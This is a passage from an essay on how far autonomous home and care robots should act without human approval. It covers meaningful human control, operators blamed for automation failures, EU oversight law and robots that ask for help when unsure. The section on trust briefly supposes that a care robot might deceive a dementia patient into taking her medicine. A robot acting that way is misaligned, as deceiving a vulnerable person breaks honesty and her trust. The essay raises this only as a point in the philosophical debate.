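A company can be responsible for a risk it chose to take even if it could not foresee the particular accident. A firm that sells ten thousand learning robots can expect a few of them to hurt someone. Matthias dismisses this statistical knowledge because it is no guarantee against error. That's true, but people don't usually need a guarantee before they blame someone. They would blame a man who fired a gun into the air over a town and hit someone, even though he couldn't predict where the bullet would land. Matthias does allow that a maker might be responsible for selling a machine without properly advertising its dangers.

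The law can also make a firm pay without proof that it was at fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some kinds of legal liability require only fairly simple causal control over events, whereas criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention and opportunity. The injured child's parents might therefore receive compensation even if nobody deserved punishment.

Responsibility can also be divided. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that responsibility for an autonomous weapon's actions can be assigned through the military chain of command. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, outlines a similar division for swarms of rescue drones. Interface engineers would be responsible for showing uncertainty accurately, operators for deciding when to step in, commanders for the mission's goals and acceptable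 risks, and the organisation for training and procedures. With the home robot, the operator might be responsible for how she handled a call, and the company for relying on a single internet connection.

These replies close only part of the gap. Longo draws on Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci's distinction between four things that can be missing before or after a harm: someone to blame, someone who can explain the decision to others, a public body that explains itself to citizens, and someone aware, able and motivated enough to prevent the harm. Compensation provides none of these. A company may promptly pay for the woman's broken wrist and still have nobody who can tell her why its robot grabbed her.

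The replies also weaken the argument that a person must make each decision. If a company can answer for its robot by designing, testing and supervising it properly, an operator does not have to approve every serious act for someone to be responsible.

Human approval also takes labor and time. Matthias remarks that if every machine could have a human expert controlling it, nobody would need the machine. Sparrow accepts that human approval would avoid his problem for a while, but expects armies to abandon it because combat is becoming too fast, enemies can attack the communication link, and a force that waits for approval will be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. Home robots don't face such enemies, but a company with one operator for every fifty robots can undercut one with an operator for every five.

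### Meaningful human control

If a person can't approve everything a robot does, supporters of human authority need another account of what control requires. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, and Liu and Xu trace it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. Governments and scholars took up the phrase before anyone had defined it precisely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to define it in a way that engineers could use.

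Some proponents of human control say that having a person in the loop is not enough. Someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on helps cause what happens, but lacks the information or options to influence it properly. Even someone who can influence the outcome may be unable to respond well under the circumstances, or may misjudge what the machine can do.

For their own account, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia can stop someone from responding to reasons. An agoraphobic, for example, may see every reason to go out and help someone in the street and still be unable to do it. Someone who has been brainwashed responds in a way that is not their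 own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a robot as part of the means by which people decide and act, and they turn each requirement into a condition on the robot and the people around it.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. Good results are not enough, because a system can get them by responding to the wrong things. Their example is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. It was really detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

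To exclude such cases, they borrow an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which considers what would have happened if the facts had been different. For the home robot, the test has two parts:

- If there were a dangerous fire, the robot would treat the situation as a dangerous fire.
- If there were no dangerous fire, the robot would not treat it as one.

The robot has to pass in many different conditions, including burnt milk in the kitchen and smoke from the landing. No detector is perfect, so people must also set a reasonable threshold for reliability. The robot's behaviour has to vary with both the smoke and people's reasons, including how well the woman understands the danger when she refuses help.

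The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. They need not be present when the effects occur. A drunk driver may be too drunk to choose anything when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving.

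The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the home robot's engineers know that its smoke detector often mistakes a burnt pan for a fire, but assume that the care company will allow for this. The care company accepts responsibility for the robot but believes that the detector is accurate. Nobody both knows about the danger and feels answerable for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and they count it as a responsibility gap.

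### Tracking and tracing on the night of the smoke

On an ordinary night, the home robot can easily meet both conditions. It keeps the door shut because its maker wanted to protect the woman, and someone at the company understands the rule and would expect complaints if the rule caused trouble.

The maker wanted the door shut to keep her safe, but when the house fills with smoke, the shut door may kill her. A robot that still obeys the rule no longer tracks its maker's reason for it. Strict obedience to a human instruction can therefore put a robot outside meaningful human control, which is a problem for any view that equates control with obedience.

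The case would be different if the maker had foreseen this situation and decided that the risk of burglary mattered more. The robot would then be doing what its maker intended, and the woman's family would know whom to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. They judge that the attack is unlawful but still under meaningful human control. Control in their sense makes someone answerable for a decision, whether or not the decision is good.

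A robot with the authority to unlock the door could satisfy both conditions without anyone approving the act. It would need to distinguish dangerous smoke from harmless smoke well enough. The company would have to decide how much a refusal counts, and someone there would have to know how the robot behaves when it is offline and accept the blame if it behaves badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a person can be in control without being close to the act in time or space. They therefore disagree with the philosopher Peter Asaro, who wants a human operator to decide on each attack by an autonomous weapon shortly before it happens.

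Longo also thinks that meaningful human control leaves room for machines to act. Rescue drones could navigate, map and search by themselves while people kept authority over the mission's purpose, its limits and the order of rescue. Liu and Xu are stricter and demand that a human make the final decision in high-risk work. People who favour meaningful human control may therefore disagree about whether the robot should be allowed to open the door.

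Changing the surroundings can make the disagreement matter less. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that if an automated car can't safely handle cyclists and pedestrians, separate lanes could keep it away from them. In the woman's home, a smoke alarm that calls the fire brigade and a neighbour with a key might help her more than a cleverer robot.

The theory's requirement of proof is the hardest to satisfy, since a system must track reasons "demonstrably and verifiably". A company can test its robot on burnt milk and a hundred other sources of smoke, but not on a situation that nobody anticipated. A cautious person could conclude that an operator should have the final say wherever the company can't demonstrate tracking. That policy is reasonable for most nights, but on this night the robot can't reach the operator.

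### The supervisor who takes the blame

Human authority can fail even when an operator is present. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people often blame the nearest operator for an accident over which she had little control. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

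Elish's first case is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers attributed the accident to human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water in a vital tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full.

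She finds a similar pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control, and they failed to recover from a stall. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused more on the pilots' confusion than on the sensors, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on that model.

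Her most recent case is that of Elaine Herzberg, who was killed by a self-driving Uber test car in March 2018 as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, with her bicycle. The car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to work out what she was or that she was moving into its path. Uber had turned off the automatic emergency braking and relied on a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty and received three years of supervised probation.

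The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Vasquez's failure to watch the road was the main cause of the crash. The authorities say she was streaming a television show, while her lawyers said she was looking at a messaging program that Uber employees used for work. The board also listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and ineffective oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. Several parties could have prevented the death, but only Vasquez received a criminal penalty.

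Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish attributes this partly to timing, because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the software. The technicians also had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, except when patients reported pain. Elish's cases show that blame can fall on people who lacked full control and suggest when this is likely, but they can't show how common it is.

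The home robot's remote operator could easily end up in this position. Suppose the connection had held, and she had ten seconds, a blurred picture of the hallway and a message recommending that she approve opening the door. The company would record her as the person who decided, whichever button she pressed. By Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's standard she would not be in meaningful control, so Elish's objection doesn't refute their theory. It does count against companies and regulators that assume a robot is under human control because an operator is on duty.

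Longo, drawing on work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, says an effective supervisor needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. Longo also cites the researcher Ben Green's warning that rules requiring a human in the loop may encourage people to rubber-stamp machines' recommendations, and may shift responsibility from designers and institutions to front-line staff. Measurements can help to show how often real supervisors fail.

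### An experiment with drone overseers

Companies often try to help supervisors by having software remove the options it classifies as unsafe. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects a supervisor's sense of responsibility, using data from 274 people recruited online to oversee a simulated delivery drone.

Each participant watched ten 40-second flight videos. In each, the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and a sound told the participant to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the rest. In the first nine flights it never removed the correct action. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that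 everyone experienced at least one failure. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that they were responsible for the crash.

People who could only accept or reject a single action recommended by the machine felt less responsible than people who had two, four or six actions to choose from. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions. Participants rejected every available action in fewer than 2% of decisions.

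The restrictions improved performance only for people left with one available action, who had no real choice. They chose correctly more often and more quickly, as expected, since the software had already found the answer. Cutting the options from six to two made no significant difference to accuracy. Faas and colleagues therefore ask whether the law should require human oversight when the safest design leaves the overseer nothing to contribute.

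The study also examined whether responsibility shifted to the developer or the AI system. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups. The paper's abstract reports the same for the AI system, but the detailed results show a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions. It is therefore unclear whether the overseers simply passed the blame to the AI system.

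On the tenth flight, no available action could have saved the drone, yet people with several actions to choose from felt more responsible for the crash than people with one. This suggests that their sense of responsibility depended more on seeming to have a choice than on any real power over the outcome. A company could exploit this by giving its operators a second, useless button. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices", which they think should not satisfy legal requirements for oversight.

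The participants were mostly untrained, nothing real was at stake, and feeling responsible is different from being responsible. The result still matters to anyone who puts a person in charge so that someone is accountable for the outcome. An operator whose screen shows only the robot's recommendation and a button to reject it is likely to feel that she didn't make the decision.

### What European law requires

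The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but not human approval of each action. *Article 14* requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

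This article covers only some robots. An AI system can count as high-risk because of its use, and Longo notes that the listed uses include emergency dispatch and emergency patient triage. It can also count as high-risk because it is a safety component of certain regulated products. A robot sold as a medical device might therefore need this kind of oversight, while a similar robot sold for fetching and tidying might not. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

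The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 deals more directly with mobile robots. It requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine at a distance, stop and restart it, or move it to a safe position. Like Article 14, it lets a supervisor halt a machine that is doing something dangerous. Neither provision would much help the woman in the smoke, because her robot has lost its connection and may harm her by staying where it is.

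## The argument for keeping robots out of settings that need moral judgement

Some critics think people should not give a robot a job that takes moral judgement. They can accept the machine ethicists' claim that a robot needs considerable autonomy to behave acceptably in varied settings, but they treat it as a reason to keep robots out of such jobs. They trace what went wrong on the night of the smoke to a much earlier decision to leave a machine alone with a frail woman.

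Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) defend this view in detail in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, where they examine and reject seven reasons that machine ethicists have given for building such agents. By artificial moral agents, they mean only robots that reason about moral questions beyond safety and security without live input from a person. They would allow robots in hospitals and homes but would not let them make moral decisions there. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills while academics continue to study the issues.

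In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan reply to each point. They conclude that some robots should become artificial moral agents and many should not, depending on the job.

### Being in a moral situation and having a moral role

Machine ethicists often present moral machines as inevitable. They argue that robots are entering hospitals, care homes and armies, where they will face moral problems, so engineers will have to equip them to reason morally.

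Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that robots will enter morally charged settings but deny that those robots therefore need moral reasoning. They think the idea of a morally charged situation has become too loose. Scheutz holds that any ordinary situation can become morally charged if what the robot does, or fails to do, could harm someone. An industrial robot that can crush a worker would then need moral reasoning, and so would an internet-connected kettle if the misuse of personal data counts as harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins find this conclusion untenable.

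More importantly, they argue that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home works among vulnerable people and could hurt one of them. Its trainers make sure it is safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Similarly, a program called Corti analyses emergency calls for patterns in breathing and speech that suggest a heart attack. It helps with matters of life and death, but the person who takes the call still decides what to do, and the emergency service doesn't have to hand that decision to the software.

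Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster doesn't need moral reasoning just because it could burn someone, but they argue that some dangerous machines do need it. Their main example is the self-driving car, which may have to choose in an emergency between hitting one person and hitting another, with no time to ask anyone.

The critics are right that giving robots moral roles isn't inevitable. A city that doesn't want cars making such choices can keep them off its streets. But a moral role sometimes comes with the job. Anyone who puts a driverless car on an ordinary street has given it the decision about where to steer in a crash, whether they meant to or not. Corti avoids that role because a call operator is always there to take it, and a therapy dog normally has a handler. The home robot has nobody to take over while its connection is down. If its job includes looking after the woman at night,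 somebody has left it to decide whether to wake her, even if no one wrote that down.

### Whether a safe machine is enough

Machine ethicists also argue that moral reasoning would stop robots from hurting people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that engineers have always had simpler ways to deal with dangerous machines, such as sensors on lift doors and guards over lawn mower blades. People also limit where they use machines, for example by keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. If the worry is harm, the two argue, makers should build safe robots and call them safe. Calling a robot "moral" encourages people to believe that it cares about them, which may help sales but is deceptive.

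Formosa and Ryan describe three kinds of case in which safety isn't enough. A robot that only avoids causing harm can still allow it, for example by not trying to pull you out of a river. A robot may also have to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robot triage nurse would if there weren't enough medicine for everyone. Or safety may conflict with something else that matters, such as a patient's right to refuse a drug. They think a robot needs moral reasoning in these cases only if handing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable.

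Formosa and Ryan have the stronger argument here. In the smoke example, the woman could die if the robot does nothing, but protecting her may mean overriding her refusal. A maker can't tell from the instruction "be safe" which the robot should do. The critics still have a point about limiting the use of robots, because a hospital that keeps human triage nurses doesn't need a robot that can weigh patients' claims fairly.

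The dispute about complexity is over how far people can limit where robots are used. Machine ethicists also point to the unpredictability of complex robots, but van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that this is a problem only if people put such machines where they can do damage. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can't predict its next move, but nobody gets hurt because it only plays Go.

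Robbins later developed this idea under the name "envelopment". Engineers envelop a machine when they know its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. A dishwasher works inside a closed box, so it can't hit anyone, whereas a humanoid robot washing dishes at a sink might. An enveloped self-driving car would drive only in special zones that had signs it could read in any weather and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers.

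Formosa and Ryan object that people would then be exposed to more dangerous human drivers everywhere else. They add that the zones would not be sealed, because a car could break down in front of another or an animal could get in. Both objections seem right, although a zone with an occasional stray animal is much easier to drive in than a high street. They extend the argument to care robots, where the harm from confinement is harder to judge. Their case for allowing cars outside the zones rests on the many lives that such cars might save, and they offer no similar estimate for robots in homes. But some care robots can't be enveloped at all, because a machine that helps a woman out of a chair can't be separated from her.

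### Trust, misuse and better judgement

Some also hope that moral competence would make the public trust robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether people are meant to trust the algorithm, its designers or the development process. They also find it inconsistent to describe a machine as unpredictable and ask people to trust it. Formosa and Ryan think people could trust the algorithm, the designers and the process, but they concede that more autonomy can make a robot harder to predict, and that a care robot might deceive a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine. They conclude that trust is not an argument for or against giving robots moral competence, so they do not refute the critics' objection.

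A moral robot might also refuse to help someone misuse it, for example in a burglary. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins worry that such machines would overrule people without understanding their circumstances. They imagine a woman who has had a few drinks at home when her partner becomes violent. She runs to her car, but its breathalyser won't let the engine start. Formosa and Ryan reply that the breathalyser fails her because it follows a fixed rule and can't take the violence into account. That is a good reply, and the home robot's locked door has the same fault. But the reply doesn't show that a more sophisticated car would judge well.

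Some enthusiasts claim that machines could be morally better than people because they never get tired, angry or biased. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that this assumes a known standard of moral truth, that good moral judgement may need emotions, and that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the ability to make them. Formosa and Ryan answer that a human driver can only act on instinct in a split-second emergency, whereas a car might have time to weigh what matters. Preferring a considered decision to an instinctive one doesn't require a theory of moral truth. These philosophers can't settle whether real robots would weigh what matters well, because that is a factual question.

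The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the loss of moral skills. Formosa and Ryan urge particular caution about care work because it exercises important moral skills and involves vulnerable people. They also acknowledge that care robots could become an excuse for neglecting isolated old people. Both concessions matter a great deal when deciding whether to put a robot in the woman's home.

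The remaining argument is that building moral machines would teach people about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt this, because human moral judgement depends on emotion, circumstance and evolution, and has little to do with the ethical theories that engineers might program. Formosa and Ryan cite the Andersons, who say that their software found a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated before. This is a reasonable argument for research, but the proposed moratorium would still allow it.

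The moratorium has a different weakness. It applies to robots that their makers claim can reason ethically, so a company could avoid it by making no such claim. A car's software might still put its passengers ahead of cyclists through a technical setting that nobody outside the company sees.

### Decisions to reserve for people

A middle position would restrict which decisions moral machines can make instead of banning the machines. They would not decide whether people live or die. They would support people's autonomy and not interfere with it. A person would always take substantial responsibility, which requires more than pressing a button to accept it.

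This leaves room for smaller moral decisions. Suppose an elderly man can think clearly but needs physical help. A robot could learn whether he cares more about his privacy or about avoiding health risks, and adjust how often it checks on him. It would be applying his values, and he could correct it.

The ban on life-and-death decisions is clear when a weapon selects a target, but much less clear in a rescue, where leaving the woman in bed may kill her and taking hold of her interferes with her autonomy. A maker that wanted to respect both limits would have to restrict where and when the robot works so that it never faced this choice alone.

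### How engineers confine a robot

Engineers already restrict robots in this way by defining an operating domain, an idea that comes from the car industry. The industry's definition, quoted in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020), includes limits on geography, time of day and which kinds of traffic or road must be present or absent. A vehicle that can no longer meet its domain's requirements must do less or stop safely, according to *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025).

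Other robots can have operating domains too. The Creative Computing Institute's *Using Go1 Edu robot dog by Unitree* sets out one for a four-legged robot at a university. Only adults who have had an induction may use it, and only in places listed in the risk assessment. They must keep it off the stairs and at least a metre from people.

A maker can similarly limit a home robot by place, speed, task and type of user. The robotics company 1X offers a humanoid called NEO for $20,000 or $499 a month, according to Merritt (2026). A Czech news article, SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, reports that 1X blocks NEO from cooking at first, and that owners can mark rooms such as the bathroom as off limits, which also stops NEO from cleaning them. 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second and a top running speed of 6.2, so software could limit the robot to walking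 speed indoors. For its wheeled robot, temi's *Safety Warning* forbids children under 13 to interact with it without constant adult supervision.

These boundaries are hard to draw well. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they can't fully specify the domain. A robot may therefore leave its domain without detecting it.

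Confining robots works best when they have one job. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) says robot vacuum cleaners are reliable because their task is fixed. It also cites a company-run test in which Figure AI's general-purpose robot completed 56% of whole tasks in 30 homes it had not seen before. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, argue that general-purpose humanoids overturn the assumption that a robot's role is tied to a narrow context. They still propose "safety envelopes" and rules for dividing tasks between humanoids and people. They also want governance to address whether a humanoid should act at all, and under whose authority.

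Keeping robots out of morally demanding settings would rule out much of what people want them for. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) ranks the uses of social robots across earlier reviews, with healthcare and well-being first, then home companionship, then education, and services in shops and public spaces well behind.

### When a cleaning robot finds someone on the floor

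A maker that limits a robot to cleaning still can't control what happens in the house while the robot works. The robot may, for example, find a resident lying in the hallway. Robotaxis restricted to approved streets face the same problem when they come upon an emergency.

*RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) presents 8,707 such situations, each with a generated image and several plausible actions that favour different values. In one, a robot finds water on a hallway floor and a crying woman crouching against the wall. It could mop up before someone slips, or attend to her. In another, it is clearing boxes from a storage area when the owner stops to look through old mementos. The scenarios show how easily a simple chore can raise a moral question, but not how often a cleaning robot would face one, because language models wrote them and Han and colleagues selected them for conflict.

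Han and colleagues also tested ten of the vision-language models that roboticists use to plan a robot's actions. By default, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When the researchers told a model to prioritise a value that conflicted with its usual preference, it chose the wrong action about 80% of the time on average. An owner who tells a cleaning robot to put her privacy first therefore can't assume that it will.

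The critics could answer that a cleaning robot that finds a fallen person only needs to stop, keep clear and call for help. That is a good answer for a vacuum cleaner, which nobody would blame for leaving the woman on the floor, because it has no arms. But 1X says NEO can lift 154 pounds (70 kilograms). If NEO finds her lying next to a spreading fire, it might be physically able to move her even if its software limits it to cleaning. Weaker arms would limit a robot more convincingly than a list of permitted chores, but they would also make it less useful.

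Limits on who may use a robot are similarly hard to apply to children. A parent can read temi's warning, but a four-year-old who wanders into the room can't, and the robot must still respond to her. With an intruder, the robot's task may itself create the problem. 1X advertises "Get the door" as something NEO can do by itself, and a robot that answers the door has to decide whom to let in unless the owner approves each caller.

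So the distinction between a moral situation and a moral role holds up well for appliances, which have few ways to act, and for machines that work beside a responsible person, but not for a strong, general-purpose robot alone with someone who needs help. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that nobody should leave such a robot alone with her. That is a powerful answer if a human carer would take the robot's place. But if the woman would otherwise be alone with a smoke alarm, removing the robot doesn't make her any safer, though it does spare the maker a hard decision.

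### What makers have ruled out

Some makers of humanoids already impose limits that would keep their robots away from her. Unitree, which sells a humanoid called the R1 from $4,900, tells users on its product page to keep "a sufficient safety distance from the robot at all times" and asks them not to use it in a hazardous manner. A robot that people must stay away from can't steady someone who is standing up. The R1 also isn't meant to make decisions yet, since Unitree told The Robot Report that it is remote-controlled and that making it autonomous would take further development.

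UBTECH, another maker of humanoids, forbids uses that its manual does not specify. It also bars people with limited sensory or cognitive abilities from using the robot without help from trained professionals. The second rule would exclude many of the people for whom others hope to build care robots.

1X is more permissive. Its *Pre-Order Terms* (October 28, 2025) limit NEO to "personal, domestic use only" and forbid buyers to resell it. That rules out work in a shop or hotel, but the terms don't list any forbidden household tasks, though buyers must accept separate terms of sale later. For chores that NEO can't do, the owner can schedule a remote worker to guide it, and SMARTmania reports that the worker can connect only with the owner's permission. This protects the owner's privacy, but a scheduled worker won't be connected when something unexpected happens at night.

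These restrictions mostly concern collisions, untrained users and tasks that the robots can't yet do. They would sometimes keep a robot out of a morally difficult situation, but only as a side effect. The European oversight rules for AI systems and mobile machinery also differ from what the critics want, since they cover supervision rather than which moral decisions a machine may face.

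## The argument for authority that shifts with the situation

A strong robot left alone overnight with a frail woman could make some decisions itself and pass others to a person, and this division could change during the night. Its maker doesn't have to put either the robot or its operator permanently in charge. On this view, who decides should depend on how much time there is, how much harm a mistake could do, and how uncertain the robot is about what to do.

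In many cases it is easy to tell who should decide. If the woman loses her balance while the robot is helping her up, it has less than a second to steady her, so it has to act without asking. If a stranger rings the doorbell at eleven at night, the robot should ask the operator, because there is time and a mistake could be serious. If she asks for her glasses and there are two pairs on the table, the robot can ask her which she wants.

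The smoke case is harder because the considerations conflict. There is little time, which is a reason to let the robot decide. But a mistake could kill the woman, and the robot can't tell a fire from burnt milk, and both are reasons to leave the decision to a person. Anyone who defends shifting authority has to explain which consideration should take priority.

### Dividing decisions between robots and people

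*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on making robots dependable, divides authority mainly by how much time there is to respond. It assigns fast physical hazards to automatic protection on the robot, since people react too slowly to prevent many collisions and falls. People would handle ambiguity, permissions, ethical judgement and decisions with serious consequences, if they have time to respond.

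This division works for the stumbling woman and the stranger at the door, but it doesn't settle who should make an ethical decision that can't wait. For a robot that can't safely carry on, the survey recommends a fallback that suits the task, such as retreating, putting down a load or handing over to a person. On the night of the smoke, no available fallback avoids the ethical question, because staying put, leaving the woman and moving her could each be wrong.

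Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, describe four kinds of human oversight for robots and other AI systems in power grids, transport and similar infrastructure. Full automation is for tasks too fast for people, such as balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds, and the machine acts within preset limits without routine human involvement. They recommend a human on the loop for predictive maintenance and a human in the loop for restoring service after a failure. With a "human in command", people set the goals, the safety limits and the points at which the machine must refer a decision to a person, and they make the strategic choices in a crisis.

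A single system may switch between these arrangements or use several at once. The home robot could steady the woman without asking, tidy the kitchen while an operator checks on it occasionally, and wait for approval before opening the door, all under emergency rules the company wrote months earlier.

Sharma and Pursiainen would generally give people more control as events become less familiar. For transport, they recommend that people supervise routine operation and approve or command actions in emergencies, because software trained on past events can behave unpredictably in new ones. They admit that stress and too much information also impair people's judgement in a crisis. But officials may have time to confer during a large power failure, which they don't have during a house fire.

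A home robot that defers more as situations become stranger has no one to defer to if the operator is unavailable in an emergency. Its maker could therefore add a rule that gives the robot more authority in such cases, allowing it a few emergency actions, such as unlocking the door, once it has detected smoke and tried for a minute to reach someone.

Such a rule also lets outsiders change what the robot may do. A burglar could cut the internet line and then blow smoke through the letterbox to trigger the robot's emergency powers. The maker can reduce this risk by preferring powers that do little harm when someone triggers them on purpose. For example, the robot could turn on lights and sound an alarm, which would put a burglar off, rather than unlock a door.

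Control can also be lost when it passes from one party to the other. Suppose the connection returns for ten seconds. The robot sends the operator a picture, stops and waits for instructions, and then the line drops again. Now neither is dealing with the smoke. The survey recommends that every transfer record who took over, when, on what information, and whether the recipient accepted. By that standard, the robot should keep its emergency powers until the operator confirms she has taken charge. It must also be able to wait safely in the meantime. *Knowing Their Limits*, from the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, describes a monitor that warns operators when a humanoid may be unable to stop safely.

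Care technology already in use leaves nearly all authority with people. In *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics*, Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo (2027) reviewed 93 systems for remote care, 16 of them with a robot body. In 67 of the systems, software analysed data, raised alerts or made recommendations, and people decided what to do. Another 22 could prepare an action under human supervision or carry one out within fixed rules. Only four of the 93 had reached sustained use, and all four were limited to analysis, alerts and recommendations. Ragusa and colleagues warn that this pattern doesn't prove that greater authority keeps a system out of service. The pattern does mean there is very little long-term experience of care robots whose authority shifts in someone's home.

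### Asking for help when unsure

A robot needs a way to measure its own uncertainty if it is to pass uncertain decisions to a person. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of options with a known chance of including the right one.

In one example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model writes out several possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. These probabilities are unreliable by themselves because language models can assign a high probability to a wrong option.

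Ren and colleagues therefore tried the model on 400 situations for which they knew the right answer. For each one, they subtracted the probability the model assigned to the right answer from 1, so a high score meant the model had done badly. They used these scores to choose a cutoff. For a target of 85%, the basic method sets the cutoff at the 341st smallest of the 400 scores, because 0.85 × 401 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341.

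Suppose the cutoff is 0.8. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.3, both remain, so the robot asks which one the person meant. If the plastic bowl gets 0.9, no other option can reach 0.2, and the robot goes ahead without asking.

As long as new situations come from the same distribution as the examples, the remaining options will include the right one at least 85% of the time, however poor the model's probabilities are. With a worse model, more options remain and the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the plans still met the target, but the share of situations that needed help rose from 67% to 86%.

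With a real robot in an office kitchen, asking for help raised the share of completed tasks from 51% to 76%. In a longer task, sorting toy food by someone's preferences, success rose from 38% to 74%, and the robot asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. These improvements are large, but the robots asked for help most of the time.

The guarantee also has limits that matter for safety. It assumes that the person always answers correctly. It holds only on average across all situations, so if one night in ten thousand involves a fire, a robot could misjudge every fire and still meet its target. The robot asks for help when it finds it hard to choose between options, regardless of how much harm the wrong choice would do.

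Ren and colleagues assumed that the robot could carry out whatever plan it chose. The robot arm in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) can also recognise when it can't do a task. Its software predicts the outcomes of ten possible movements, and a vision-language model compares descriptions of those outcomes with the instruction. If one outcome clearly fits, the arm goes ahead. If several could fit, it asks a question, and if none does, it asks a person to take over the controls.

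Yuan and colleagues also had to stop the robot from asking too much. When the model reasoned step by step before giving its probabilities, it sometimes asked for clarification in nearly every case. They got better results by having the model first list what the person might mean. For example, if a user asks for a block to be put in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, the model lists the possibility that they are left-handed. In a task that involved sorting a cup into one of two bins, human help took up about 6% of the robot's steps. The figure was 10% when people watched and stepped in as they saw fit, and 16% when the robot called for help whenever several versions of its control software disagreed.

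*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose a success rate for whole tasks, then sets the robot's threshold for asking for help by running practice tasks and counting failures. In simulation, the method reached the chosen rate in 11 of 12 settings. With one of the three control models, the robot asked for help at 49% of its decision points, which raised average success from 62.8% to 72%. Asking equally often at random raised it only to 65.5%, so the method picked useful moments to ask. But the helper was another trained program, and few people would tolerate a robot that asked them for help at about half of its decision points.

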